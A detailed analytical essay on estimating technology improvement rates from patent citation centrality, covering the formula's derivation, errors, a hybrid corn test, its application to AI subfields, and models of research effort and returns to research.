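The last three correlations are not statistically significant. The best measure, citations received within three years, combines a patent's importance with how soon other inventors use it. Its correlation with k is 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in k. Benson and Magee randomly split the domains into two halves ten times, and the correlation varied little between halves (a standard deviation of 0.07). The two best measures also worked about as well when they left out up to 12 years of the most recent patents.

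Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, give the resulting formula as

k = −31.13 + 0.0155 · Y + 0.1406 · C

where Y is the average publication year of the domain's patents and C is the average number of citations they receive within three years. World Economic Forum (2015) reported that its estimates closely matched the observed rates, but those were the same rates that Benson and Magee had used to fit it.

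The formula also makes k drift upward over time. As new patents accumulate, Y rises, and each ten-year rise adds 0.155 to k even if the technology hasn't changed. If patent lawyers everywhere start citing more patents, C rises, which also increases k. For a domain with old, seldom-cited patents, k can be negative.

In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) corrected the patent measures for changes in patenting habits and compared them more strictly. They fitted a regression with one measure on a random half of 30 domains, used it to predict k for the other half, and repeated this with new random halves. They also repeated the test for successive past years, using only patents granted by then. Centrality, which depends on how many chains of citation pass through a patent, predicted k most accurately, and its accuracy depended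 least on the choice of domains and years. It explained about 64% of the variance.

### The calculation

Singh and colleagues estimate a domain's rate in six steps.

1. Find the domain's patents. American and international patent offices use separate classification systems, so a patent that falls in the relevant class of both is more likely to belong. For milling machines, the patents are those in both US class 409 and international class B23C. The match is imperfect: in the 28 domains that Benson and Magee used, between 67% and 97% of the patents were relevant.
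2. Count the citation paths through each patent. Multiply the number of paths that lead back from it to earlier patents by the number that lead forward to later ones. Suppose patent P cites A and B, and A cites C. Three paths lead back from P: to A, to B, and through A to C. If two later patents cite P and nobody has cited those two yet, two paths lead forward, and the count is 3 × 2 = 6.
3. Compare the count with chance. Randomize the citation network 1,000 times and count the paths through the same patent each time. Subtract the average random count from the real one and divide by the standard deviation of the random counts.
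4. Rank the results among patents granted in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank of 0.8 means that the patent is more central than 80% of that year's patents.
5. Average the ranks over the domain. Call the average μ.
6. Calculate the rate:

k = e^(6.22μ − 4.97) · e^(σ²/2)

For example, if five patents have ranks of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, then μ = 0.6. The first factor is e^(−1.24) = 0.29, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.4 years. (A real domain usually has hundreds or thousands of patents.)

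Step 3 matters because the network keeps growing and inventors now cite more patents than they used to, so raw path counts cannot be compared across decades. Step 4 removes any remaining difference between years.

Singh and colleagues measured each patent's centrality three years after its grant, to give later patents time to cite it. Triulzi and colleagues instead used the centrality of the patents that a domain's patents cite, which a forecaster can calculate without waiting. Their formula has almost the same coefficients, 6.16 and −5.02.

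### The correction term and the ceiling

The factor e^(σ²/2) is needed because the regression predicts ln k. If errors in ln k are normally distributed, e^(6.22μ − 4.97) is the median rate for domains with a given μ. The mean is higher because a positive error in ln k raises k by more than an equal negative error lowers it. Multiplying the median by e^(σ²/2) gives the mean.

The σ² in the formula is the variance of the forecast error in ln k, as can be worked out from the tables in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020). Regressing ln k on centrality across the 30 domains reproduces the coefficients of both formulas. The published estimates are 20% to 25% higher than e^(6.16μ − 5.02), so σ² must be between about 0.37 and 0.44. It is smallest for domains of average centrality and larger for those further from the average,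 as the variance of a regression's forecast error should be. It cannot be the variance of centrality among a domain's own patents, because centrality lies between 0 and 1 and so has a variance of at most 0.25.

The 64% from the same regression refers to variation in ln k, so it is not directly comparable with the 58% for early citations, which refers to variation in k.

The table applies Singh and colleagues' formula to several values of μ. The last column assumes that they use the same kind of variance, estimated from the same 30 domains.

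| μ | k before correction | Doubling time before correction | k after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 15 years | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 4.5 years | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 1.3 years | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 8 months | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4 months | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 months | 4.7 |

Raising μ by 0.1 multiplies the uncorrected k by 1.86, so a small mistake in selecting the patents can change the forecast a lot.

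Because μ cannot exceed 1, the highest estimate the formula can give before the correction is e^1.25 = 3.5, or about a 33-fold improvement each year. A domain would reach this limit only if every one of its patents ranked at the top of its year. The limit comes from using an average rank as the predictor, not from the physics or economics of technology, so a technology that improved faster would still get an estimate below it.

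### Rates for 1,757 domains

Singh and colleagues extended the method from 30 domains to almost all US patents. The published version of their study, *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), divides 97.2% of them among 1,757 domains and predicts a rate for each domain.

According to MIT News, predicted improvement rates range from 2% a year for mechanical skin treatment for hair removal and wrinkles to 216% a year for "dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels". More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. Those predicted to improve faster than computer chips are mostly software and algorithms.

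These percentages are probably values of k, since k is what the formula produces. MIT News gives the rate for chips as 36.5% in one place and 42% in another. The first is close to the k of 0.363 observed for processors, and the second is close to the annual gain from doubling every two years. If 216% means k = 2.16, the fastest domain improves almost ninefold a year, and its μ would be about 0.88. If 216% is the annual gain, the domain improves only 3.2-fold a year.

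Most domains improve more slowly than k = 0.25, the rate at which performance doubles every 2.8 years. A forecaster who knows little about a new technology and assumes it will keep pace with chips is therefore assuming that it belongs to a small minority of fast-improving domains.

### Why central technologies might improve faster

Singh and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for why some domains improve faster than others. One is that some domains can borrow more from other fields. An optical communication system improves when somebody invents a purer glass, a better laser or a more efficient code, even if the inventor was working on something else. Patents in such a domain would tend to lie on many citation chains, because they draw on many lines of work and other inventors build on them.

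The other explanation is that products improve faster when their parts interact less. Suppose a change to one part has a 50% chance of causing no trouble in each part connected to it. With two connected parts, the change works 25% of the time. With five, it works about 3% of the time. Designers of a combustion engine must handle heat, vibration and wear together, whereas a programmer can often replace one module without touching the rest. Products with fewer interactions can also absorb ideas from elsewhere more easily, so the two effects may reinforce each other.

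The correlation alone does not establish either explanation. Benson and Magee found a correlation of only 0.11 between the share of a domain's citations that go to patents in other domains and its rate of improvement, which was weaker than they had expected. That is evidence against the simplest version of the borrowing explanation, although the share of direct citations is a cruder measure than centrality, which also counts indirect paths. Contrary to what Benson and Magee expected, domains closer to science did not improve faster, even when the test used only the 100 most cited patents in each domain.

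The causation could also run the other way. A technology that is already improving quickly attracts inventors, whose patents cite the earlier ones and make them more central. Measuring centrality early reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because inventors may have noticed the rapid progress before they filed.

Benson and Magee think that underlying features of a technology affect both its patents and its performance, and they reject the idea that patent measures themselves cause progress. A government could not speed up wind power by making turbine companies cite more patents. A correlation is enough for forecasting, but only while the relationship between citations and progress stays the same.

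### How large the errors are

Triulzi and Magee's published estimates are within a factor of two of the observed rate for 21 of the 30 domains. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the regression used data from the same 30 domains.

| Domain | Observed k | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Wireless communication | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Optical communication | 0.65 | 0.38 |
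| Genome sequencing | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Magnetic materials | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Electronic computation | 0.33 | 1.02 |

For a new domain of average centrality, the forecast-error variance implies a 95% range for k that extends about a factor of 3.6 above and below the estimate. If μ = 0.5, k could plausibly range from 0.04 to 0.56. Over ten years, the central estimate is a 4.7-fold improvement, with a range of 1.5-fold to about 280-fold that future shocks would widen further.

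Some of this error comes from the observed rates. The records for 3D printing and fuel cells have only five data points each, and those for milling machines and MRI scanners have six. Even a perfect prediction of the true rate would differ from a rate fitted to so few measurements.

Electronic computation is the most worrying case for anyone interested in software. It is the most central of the 30 domains, at 0.78 on the measure that Triulzi and colleagues used, with the next at 0.68. The formula overestimates its rate threefold, so over ten years it would predict a 27,000-fold improvement where the observed rate gives a 27-fold one. Part of the gap may come from the choice of measure, because the observed rate is for computations per second regardless of price. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell at a rate of 0.64 after 1980, which is closer to the formula's 1.02 but still well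 below it.

None of the 30 domains is software proper, and none has an observed rate above 0.65. The estimates for the fastest software domains therefore come from extending the curve beyond nearly all the data. The single domain at the high-centrality end falls well below the curve. The relationship may still be exponential there, or it may flatten out, but one domain is too few to tell. The method is attractive for software because it doesn't need performance records, but without those records its estimates are hard to check.

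Software patents may also be unrepresentative of the field. Benson and Magee note that some discoveries are not patentable and companies keep some inventions secret. If the companies making the fastest progress patent little of their work, the centrality of the remaining patents could be a poor guide to the domain's rate of improvement.

Most of the evidence comes from Magee's group, which has a stake in the method. MIT News reports that the researchers founded a company, TechNext, to develop the system and applied for a patent on it. Independent tests on domains not used in the fitting would therefore be especially valuable.

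### The check on hybrid corn

Barry and her co-authors, two of whom had helped develop the method, tested earlier versions of it on hybrid corn, which was not one of the original 28 domains. Hybrid corn suits such a test because universities publish yearly field trials and many patents include the yield of the variety they protect.

Using patents and trials in Illinois, Kentucky and Ohio, they found that yield per acre improved at a k between 0.012 and 0.024. Weather could have distorted the trend, so for two regions of Illinois they also divided each year's best yield by that of a variety that had stayed in the region's trials for several years. This gave rates similar to the first estimates, although one region improved almost twice as fast as the other.

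They then estimated k from patents alone, with the formula of Benson and Magee and with an early centrality model:

k = e^(5.06μ + 10.13Z − 5.85)

Here μ is the average centrality of cited patents, and Z is the yearly growth rate of the cumulative number of highly cited patents. Each model was run on hybrid varieties, on the inbred lines that breeders cross to make them, and on both together.

| Patents | Filed up to | Benson and Magee's formula | Early centrality model |
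|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids | 2005 | −0.015 | 0.015 |
| Hybrids | 2013 | 0.51 | 28.5 |
| Inbred lines | 2005 | −0.016 | 0.17 |
| Inbred lines | 2013 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Both | 2005 | −0.015 | 0.043 |
| Both | 2013 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Only one of the twelve estimates falls within the observed range. The worst, 28.5, implies that corn yields rise more than two trillion-fold every year.

Corn patenting changed suddenly, although corn breeding did not. Barry and colleagues found that filings for hybrids rose from about 50 a year before 2008 to about 200 a year afterwards. The average number of earlier patents cited by each patent rose from two before 1998 to nine after 2003. Pioneer and Monsanto held 75% of the patents, and companies often cited their own. Among Pioneer varieties tested in Kentucky, 84% of the citations came from other Pioneer patents. A change in how one or two legal departments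 worked could therefore shift the statistics for the whole domain.

The growth term Z caused the absurd result. Without it, the early centrality model cannot produce a k above 0.45, even if every cited patent has the highest possible rank. Before 2005 there were no highly cited corn patents, so Z was zero and the estimate was reasonable.

The later formula drops Z and compares each patent with randomized networks, which should make it more stable. But hybrid corn is one of the 30 domains used to fit the formula, so it is no longer an independent test. Even so, the formula gives corn a rate of 0.048, four times the observed 0.012 in the same data and twice the highest rate from the field trials. Ranking patents against all others from the same year corrects for a general change in citation habits, but not for a change within one industry.

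A forecaster can check for this problem by calculating μ separately for patents from successive five-year periods, and again after removing citations between patents of the same company. If μ jumps when filing or citation habits change, or depends heavily on one company, the estimate is unreliable.

### Adding a short performance record

A patent estimate is most useful as a starting point that a forecaster revises once measurements exist. Suppose patents give a central k of 0.29, with a standard error of 0.64 in ln k. Four years of performance data then give k = 0.70 with a standard error of 0.25, or about 0.36 in ln k. Weighting each value of ln k by the inverse of its variance gives the patents 24% of the weight and the measurements 76%, for a combined estimate of k = 0.57.

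The patents would get more weight if there were only one or two noisy years of measurements, and would barely affect the result after a decade of fairly steady data. The weights assume that the two errors are independent and that the technology resembles the 30 domains the formula is based on. The patents should get less than the calculated weight for a software domain, because the formula has never been tested on software.

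## What patents say about AI, and how that compares with events

*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, 2024) applies the patent formula to AI because AI has no agreed measure of performance. A complete measure would have to cover accuracy, speed, energy use, ease of interpretation and several other qualities, some of which are hard to express as numbers. The patent data end in September 2020, so we can compare the estimates with about six years of later events.

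### Selecting 19,978 patents

The study used a citation network of more than six million US patents with about 85 million citations between them. No single patent class contains all AI inventions, so the researchers first tried a search scheme from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Many of the most central patents it returned had little to do with the branch of AI they were supposed to belong to. They switched to a stricter OECD scheme, under which a patent counts as AI if it meets any one of three conditions:

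- It belongs to one of a list of AI-related international patent classes.
- It belongs to one of a second list of classes and contains an AI keyword.
- It contains three AI keywords, whatever its class.

Many patents mention AI only as background, so the researchers searched for keywords only in each patent's abstract and in its claims, which define what it protects. This left 19,978 patents. They grouped these by technical method, such as deep learning, and by application, such as computer vision, and a patent could belong to several groups. For each group, they calculated the average centrality of the patents it cites and converted that into a rate of improvement.

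### The estimated rates

| Branch of AI | Type | k | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language generation | Application | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| Predictive analytics | Application | 1.38 | 4.0 |
| Dialogue | Application | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Rule-based machine learning | Method | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Multi-task learning | Method | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Logic programming | Method | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Speech processing | Application | 0.72 | 2.1 |
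| Autonomous vehicles | Application | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Robotics | Application | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Computer vision | Application | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Application | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Natural language generation, which is software that writes text, has a rate of 1.96, meaning a 7.1-fold improvement each year, or a doubling about every four months. Rule-based machine learning finds many local rules, each covering part of the data, instead of one model for all of it. Its rate of 0.92 means a 2.5-fold improvement each year and is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for technical methods. Neural networks and deep learning (neural networks with many layers) were below that average.

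Rezazadegan and colleagues compared AI as a whole with the 30 domains used to fit the formula, and only optical telecommunication ranked higher. They appear to have compared AI's estimated rate with the other domains' observed rates, because optical telecommunication has the highest observed rate, 0.65, while electronic computation has the highest estimated rate. If so, AI's overall rate is below 0.65, which is less than a doubling each year. The overall rate is probably low because computer vision appears in 49% of AI patents by WIPO's count.

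Second place out of 30 is less impressive when compared with other software. In the 2020 version of their study of 1,757 domains, Singh and colleagues estimated rates of 2.29 for client-server network software and 1.78 for data management, and the 20 fastest domains all involved software. Their rate for a domain covering image analysis and digital watermarking was 0.42, close to the 0.47 for computer vision. The similar rates suggest that the vision estimate does not depend much on how the patents were selected. They do not show that the formula is right, because both studies used the same one.

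### Text generation did advance quickly

The high rank of text generation fits later events, as language models became the leading AI products. The researchers cite ChatGPT and similar systems as support.

This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The patents predate ChatGPT, but the paper came out well after it, in April 2024, when readers already knew which branch of AI had taken off. Even a random ranking of a dozen applications would put text generation first one time in twelve. The researchers also point to a burst of activity in generative AI, although they had criticized other studies for treating activity as progress. They had noted that wind power has more patents than MRI (2,493 against 1,769) but improves much more slowly.

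Measurements of algorithmic progress provide a rough check on the patent estimates. For image recognition, published estimates of k are 0.52 and 0.92, compared with the patent estimate of 0.47 for computer vision. For language models, the computation needed to reach a fixed loss fell with a k of 1.04 from 2012 to 2023, compared with the patent estimate of 1.96 for text generation. The patent estimates correctly rank language above vision but probably overstate the gap, because the patent rate for text generation is about four times that for vision, while the measured rate for language is at most about twice that for images.

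The check is rough because the patent formula doesn't specify what is improving. A k of 1.96 implies an 18,000-fold gain over five years, but that could mean cheaper text, better text or less computation.

### Deep learning did not stall

The low rank of deep learning is much harder to reconcile with events. The language models that made text generation successful are deep neural networks, as are the models behind the rapid rise in test scores and time horizons since 2020. Rule-based learning produced no comparable series of record-setting systems.

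A technology's rate of improvement should exclude gains from spending, and companies may have paid for much of this progress by training larger models. But deep learning also improved quickly with spending held constant. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year since 2023. That is a rate of k = 1.8, twice the patent-based rate for rule-based learning. The lowest estimate, k = 0.45, comes from small models trained with public methods. Nobody has measured rule-based learning in the same way, so the two can't be strictly compared.

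Rezazadegan and colleagues also inferred that deep learning might run into a shortage of computing power. They cited a finding that improving a model's performance x-fold requires, in practice, x⁹ times as much computation, so doubling performance would require 512 times as much. Reaching that level would take 4.4 years if training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, and just under two years if better algorithms also cut the computation needed sixfold each year. Rapid progress is therefore still possible as long as spending keeps growing and chips and algorithms keep improving.

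By late 2026, this bottleneck had not stopped progress. The concern about cost was reasonable, and a shortage of power or money could still slow deep learning. But patent centrality was weak evidence for this warning, because the number of citation paths through a patent doesn't measure how much computation an invention needs.

Multi-task learning trains one model to do several tasks. Its success is easier to defend, since a modern language model can translate, summarize and write software with a single network. The study found that deep learning patents overlap heavily with multi-task learning patents, so the two are not really competitors. This is a problem for any ranking that treats them as separate technologies with separate rates of improvement.

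### Do the paper's qualifications save the result?

The paper's main defence of deep learning's low rank is that it applies only to deep learning as a theoretical field, while uses in language and vision count towards those applications. This explains how deep learning can rank low while natural language generation ranks first, but it also leaves the deep learning estimate with little practical meaning. Magee's group fitted the formula to domains that each serve one function, as natural language generation does, whereas deep learning is a body of knowledge with many functions.

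Rezazadegan and colleagues also say that their results concern industrial, patented AI and may not reflect academic research or open-source work. That is a fair limit for a description of patents, but their conclusion also recommends the estimates as a guide to which branches deserve investment, and suggests that deep learning should borrow from faster-improving fields such as rule-based learning. The qualifications don't make the investment advice sound, because an investor who followed it in 2020 by moving money from deep learning to rule-based learning would have missed the main advance of the period.

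Statistical error is a better explanation for the ranking. Suppose deep learning's estimated k were 0.46, half that of rule-based learning. The formula's errors in ln k have a standard deviation of about 0.64 per domain. If the errors were independent, the chance that rule-based learning actually improves faster would be only 78%. A formula that works moderately well on average can therefore still get one ordering wrong, which is also a reason not to pick technologies by small differences in rank.

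Estimates above about 1.0 have another problem, because they require a higher centrality than any of the 30 domains used to fit the formula. This affects text generation, predictive analytics, dialogue and sentiment analysis (k = 1.15). The formula already overestimated the most central of the 30.

The paper's description of the calculation also mixes two versions of the formula: it uses the centrality of cited patents but prints the coefficients for the centrality of a domain's own patents. It also describes σ as the spread of centrality within a domain, when σ² should be the variance of the forecast error. If the calculation followed this description, the coefficients would raise a typical estimate by about 10%, and the smaller correction term would lower it by 6% to 20%. Both effects are small compared with the formula's general uncertainty.

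### How patents misrepresent AI

The estimated rate depends on which inventions people file patents on and which earlier patents those filings cite. AI differs from most of the 30 domains used to fit the model in several ways that affect both.

| Feature of AI | Effect on the patent record | Likely effect on estimated k |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Important ideas appear only in papers, which breaks citation chains | Too low for fields led by researchers |
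| Open-source release | Others build on free code without citing a patent | Too low for widely shared methods |
| Secrecy | Companies keep methods to themselves | Too low if they hide their most influential inventions, otherwise unclear |
| Limits on patenting abstract methods | Applicants describe a method as part of a device or service | Shifts credit from methods to applications |
| Grant delays | The newest work is missing | Too low if progress has sped up, too high if it has slowed |
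| Patents that apply AI to something else | Centrality partly reflects the other technology | Pulled towards that technology's rate |

Estimates of k can fall sharply when important inventions are missing from the patent data. Suppose a field has ten inventions, three with a centrality of 0.95 and seven with 0.5. Their average centrality is 0.635, which gives k = 0.36 before the correction term. If researchers publish the three most central inventions without patenting them, the average falls to 0.5 and k to 0.16. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, was never patented. Google patented the Transformer, but Meta released its Llama models and the PyTorch programming library openly.

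Work that is published in a paper but not patented can also lower the centrality of the patents in the data. If a paper builds on one patent and a later patent builds on the paper, the two patents may have no citation path between them. Deep learning has relied heavily on open papers and code, so this problem probably lowers its estimate more than the estimate for a branch whose inventors mostly work in industry.

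Applications generally have higher improvement rates than methods. Rezazadegan and colleagues suggest this is because applications use the best of the underlying methods, but legal limits may also contribute. American and European law restrict patents on abstract ideas, so an inventor with a new learning method has a reason to claim a translation system or a camera that uses it. The patent may then count partly or wholly as an application.

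The estimates reflect older technology than their 2020 cut-off suggests. A patent granted in 2020 describes an earlier invention, and the study measured the centrality of the still older patents it cites. The averages also give patents from decades ago as much weight as recent ones. Deep learning changed greatly during the 2010s, so its old patents may provide little information about its later rate of improvement.

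Patents that span more than one domain could account for the study's apparent success. A patent on text generation may also describe a web service or a database, and those software domains have estimated rates of about 1.8 to 2.3. The rate for text generation, 1.96, falls within that range, so it may reflect the central position of internet software more than any special promise in language models. Recalculating the rate without patents that also belong to network or database classes would test this.

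### What counts as an AI patent?

The choice of which patents to count as AI can change the result as much as the choice of formula. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of identifying AI patents among US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. Keywords alone found 67,187 patents, WIPO's scheme 158,652, citations to AI research 178,004, and a machine-learning classifier from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) 595,047. Only 1.36% of the patents identified by at least one method were identified by all four. In recent years, growth sped up under the keyword and WIPO methods but slowed under the other two.

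More than 87% of the 19,978 patents that Rezazadegan and colleagues selected also count as AI in the USPTO's dataset, but those patents make up only about 3% of the USPTO's much larger set.

The USPTO released its Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset in 2021. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version, which covers 15.4 million patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. It gives the probability that each document involves each of eight components of AI, including machine learning, vision, speech and hardware. The researchers improved the classifier by using a language model trained on patents and by having people label documents that an earlier classifier had difficulty classifying.

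The old and new versions disagree on 55% of the documents that either one identifies as AI. To find out which was right more often, the team manually checked 229 disagreements from 2019. They measured precision, the share of identified documents that concern AI, and recall, the share of AI documents that the classifier finds. On these difficult cases, the new version had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one. The new version did worse on AI hardware, where it is hard to tell chips designed for AI from general improvements in computing.

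People also find the boundary hard to judge. In tests of the original dataset, the USPTO's own examiners had a precision of only 35%. The updated dataset's default cut-off of 50% probability identifies too many documents, so Pairolero and colleagues suggest cut-offs between 81% and 90% to better estimate the total amount of AI in patent documents.

Suppose genuine AI patents have an average centrality of 0.8, and the patents wrongly included average 0.5, the same as all patents. A set with 97% precision then gives k = 0.95 before the correction term. At 40.5% precision, the average centrality drops to 0.62 and k to 0.33. If the wrongly included patents were mostly fast-moving internet software, k would be too high instead of too low. Poor recall matters less as long as the missing patents resemble the ones found.

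The original USPTO classifier achieved 40.5% precision on documents outside its training examples. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall for a new classifier. The two precision figures aren't directly comparable. The new classifier was trained and tested on documents from one collection, which the USPTO had assembled mainly from clear cases, whereas the original was tested on a random sample that included borderline ones.

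Fang and colleagues identified 876,668 US AI patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 Chinese ones granted from 2010 to 2023. They studied patent numbers, market value and citations, but did not estimate improvement rates. China has recently granted more AI patents per year than the United States, so a citation network limited to US patents may now omit more of the field than it did in 2020.

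Other recent work also focuses on identifying AI patents, including *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies* (D’Alessandro, 2025). Better identification would help researchers re-estimate k, but no one appears to have published updated versions of the 2024 rates.

Deep learning looks more important under a different citation measure. OECD's *What technologies are at the core of AI?* selects core AI patents by how often other AI patents cite them, and finds that deep learning has recently become more prominent among them. These citations measure influence within AI instead of centrality across all technology, and they don't provide a yearly rate of improvement. Still, the finding suggests that giving recent patents more weight could change deep learning's position.

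### Using papers instead of patents

Rezazadegan and colleagues propose adding research papers to the method, starting with citations between preprints on arXiv, where AI researchers commonly post papers before presenting them at conferences. Papers appear sooner than patents and include many ideas that patents leave out. Nobody appears to have carried out this proposal and published the resulting improvement rates.

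The patent formula's coefficients describe how patent centrality relates to progress in 30 domains, so a forecaster who used the centrality of papers instead would need a new regression. That regression would require measured rates of improvement for many branches of AI, but only a few, such as image recognition and language modelling, have usable records.

Citations also mean something different in papers than in patents. Patent applicants have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier inventions, whereas researchers often cite their own work or papers they haven't used. A popular test or survey could become very central in the citation network without improving any model. Papers don't solve the problem of secrecy either, because a company that keeps a method out of its patents can also keep it out of its papers.

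A network that combines patents and papers might do better than papers alone. The science-citation method that Hötte and colleagues tested already links patents to the AI research they cite. Adding those papers to the network would restore some of the chains that break when an important idea has no patent. The combined measure would still need testing against performance records not used to fit it.

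### When a patent-based rate is worth using

Forecasters should use measured rates of improvement for language models and image recognition. Patents are more useful for a specialized application with no performance record, especially one where companies sell physical products and routinely patent their improvements. Industrial robots, for example, suit patent-based forecasting better than a new way of training neural networks does. The domain should have a clear function, and the forecaster should read a sample of its patents to check that the inventions serve that function.

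It's also worth repeating the estimate with at least two methods of selecting patents, and again with only recent patents. If the results differ widely, the forecast should show the whole range.

Even a stable estimate of k leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. If a forecaster takes the 0.59 for robotics as the central value, the formula's usual 95% range, a factor of about 3.6 in each direction, puts the true k between 0.16 and 2.1. Over two years, the central forecast is a 3.3-fold improvement, but the range runs from 1.4-fold to 70-fold. Such a forecast may be enough to decide whether robotics deserves closer study, but not to set a budget or a delivery date.

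## Allowing for changes in research effort

A fitted rate of improvement usually comes from years in which research effort was growing. AI developers cannot multiply their staff and computing budgets forever, so a forecaster needs to know whether a technology would keep improving at the same rate if research effort stopped growing.

### Two answers

Christopher Magee's group thinks performance would keep improving exponentially even if research effort did not grow exponentially, because it did so in cases where patent numbers did not grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues use patents as a measure of effort because other studies have found that patent numbers tend to rise with research spending.

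*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reaches the opposite conclusion. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calculates the number of researchers by dividing total research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the pay of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

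The estimated increase in research spending depends on which spending is included. Weighting each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives an eightfold increase from 1971 to 2014. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold increase, but Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth overstates the industry's. By every measure, each researcher contributed less to the growth rate than before. Bloom and colleagues found the same decline for most of the crops and medical treatments they studied, and in more than 85% of a large sample of companies.

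These figures don't prove that chips needed the extra researchers, because if effort and performance both grow exponentially, the data look the same whether effort caused the progress or the chips would have improved anyway. (Cumulative production is hard to separate from time for the same reason.) Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, examined this problem using Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy. Productivity and the number of researchers had a correlation of 0.974, so 66 years of data were only about as useful as three for estimating the parameters separately. They could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect (p = 0.13).

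The patent evidence has a different weakness. Changes in patent law can raise or lower the number of patents without changing the amount of research. Erdil and colleagues point out that performance will then seem not to respond to effort even if it does.

### The research equation

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the chip study, introduced the standard equation in 1995:

growth of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

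Here A is the technology's level, S is research effort, α is a constant, and the improvement rate k is the growth rate of A. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Doubling S multiplies k by 2^λ, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With effort fixed, each doubling of A divides k by 2^β. Magee's position corresponds to λ = β = 0, which makes k constant.

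To find the rate that steady growth in effort can sustain, take logarithms:

ln k = ln α + λ · ln S − β · ln A

If effort grows at a continuous rate g, then ln S rises by g a year and ln A rises by k. So ln k changes by λ·g − β·k a year. When k is high, this is negative and k falls. When k is low, it is positive and k rises. The rate settles where the two terms are equal:

k = (λ/β) · g = r · g

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. If r = 1.2, then 1% more research effort eventually raises the technology's level by 1.2%.

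Suppose r = 1.2 and effort grows 30% a year. Then g = ln(1.3) = 0.262 and k = 1.2 × 0.262 = 0.315, so the technology improves 37% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

### When effort stops growing

Now suppose effort stays at its current level. Solving the equation gives a rate after t years of

k(t) = k(0) / (1 + λ·g·t)

where g is the rate at which effort used to grow. Progress slows down but never stops. The rate halves after 1/(λ·g) years, so the slowdown comes soonest in fields where effort had been growing fastest.

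If effort grows at a new rate g′ instead, performance improves over t years by a factor of

[1 + (g/g′) · (e^(λ·g′·t) − 1)]^(r/λ)

The table gives the improvement over ten years for the example above. Bloom and colleagues usually assume λ = 1, and Erdil and colleagues found a value close to 0.4 for a chess program.

| Future growth of effort | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 | Time trend alone |
|---|---|---|---|
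| 30% a year | 23-fold | 23-fold | 23-fold |
| 10% a year | 7.5-fold | 12-fold | 23-fold |
| None | 4.7-fold | 8.6-fold | 23-fold |

With λ = 1, the equation implies that chip density would have risen about a thousandfold from 1971 to 2014 if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. Density instead rose about three-million-fold as effort grew.

The delay also weakens the case that effort doesn't matter. If effort in some field had grown 5% a year and then levelled off, k would take about 20 years to halve even with λ = 1. The usual yearly shocks could hide a decline this slow. Research in other fields might also keep a technology improving after its own patents level off.

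### Estimates of r for software

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort. This works if both have grown steadily for long enough. Otherwise it can be badly wrong, as Erdil and colleagues found with Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having versions play each other, and Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and daily tests grew 23%, which suggests r = 2.4. When they fitted the full equation and allowed for random jumps, they got r = 0.83.

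With the fitted λ of 0.39, Stockfish's rate of improvement would take more than a decade to adjust to a change in the growth of research effort. The data cover about the same length of time, so dividing the two growth rates was bound to be unreliable.

Each of the other software records contained only one average doubling time. Erdil and colleagues combined that doubling time with the number of people publishing papers in the field and broad starting assumptions about λ and β. The table gives their median estimates.

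| Software | Efficiency data | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 255 measurements since 2013 | 0.83 | About 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubling every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | Doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

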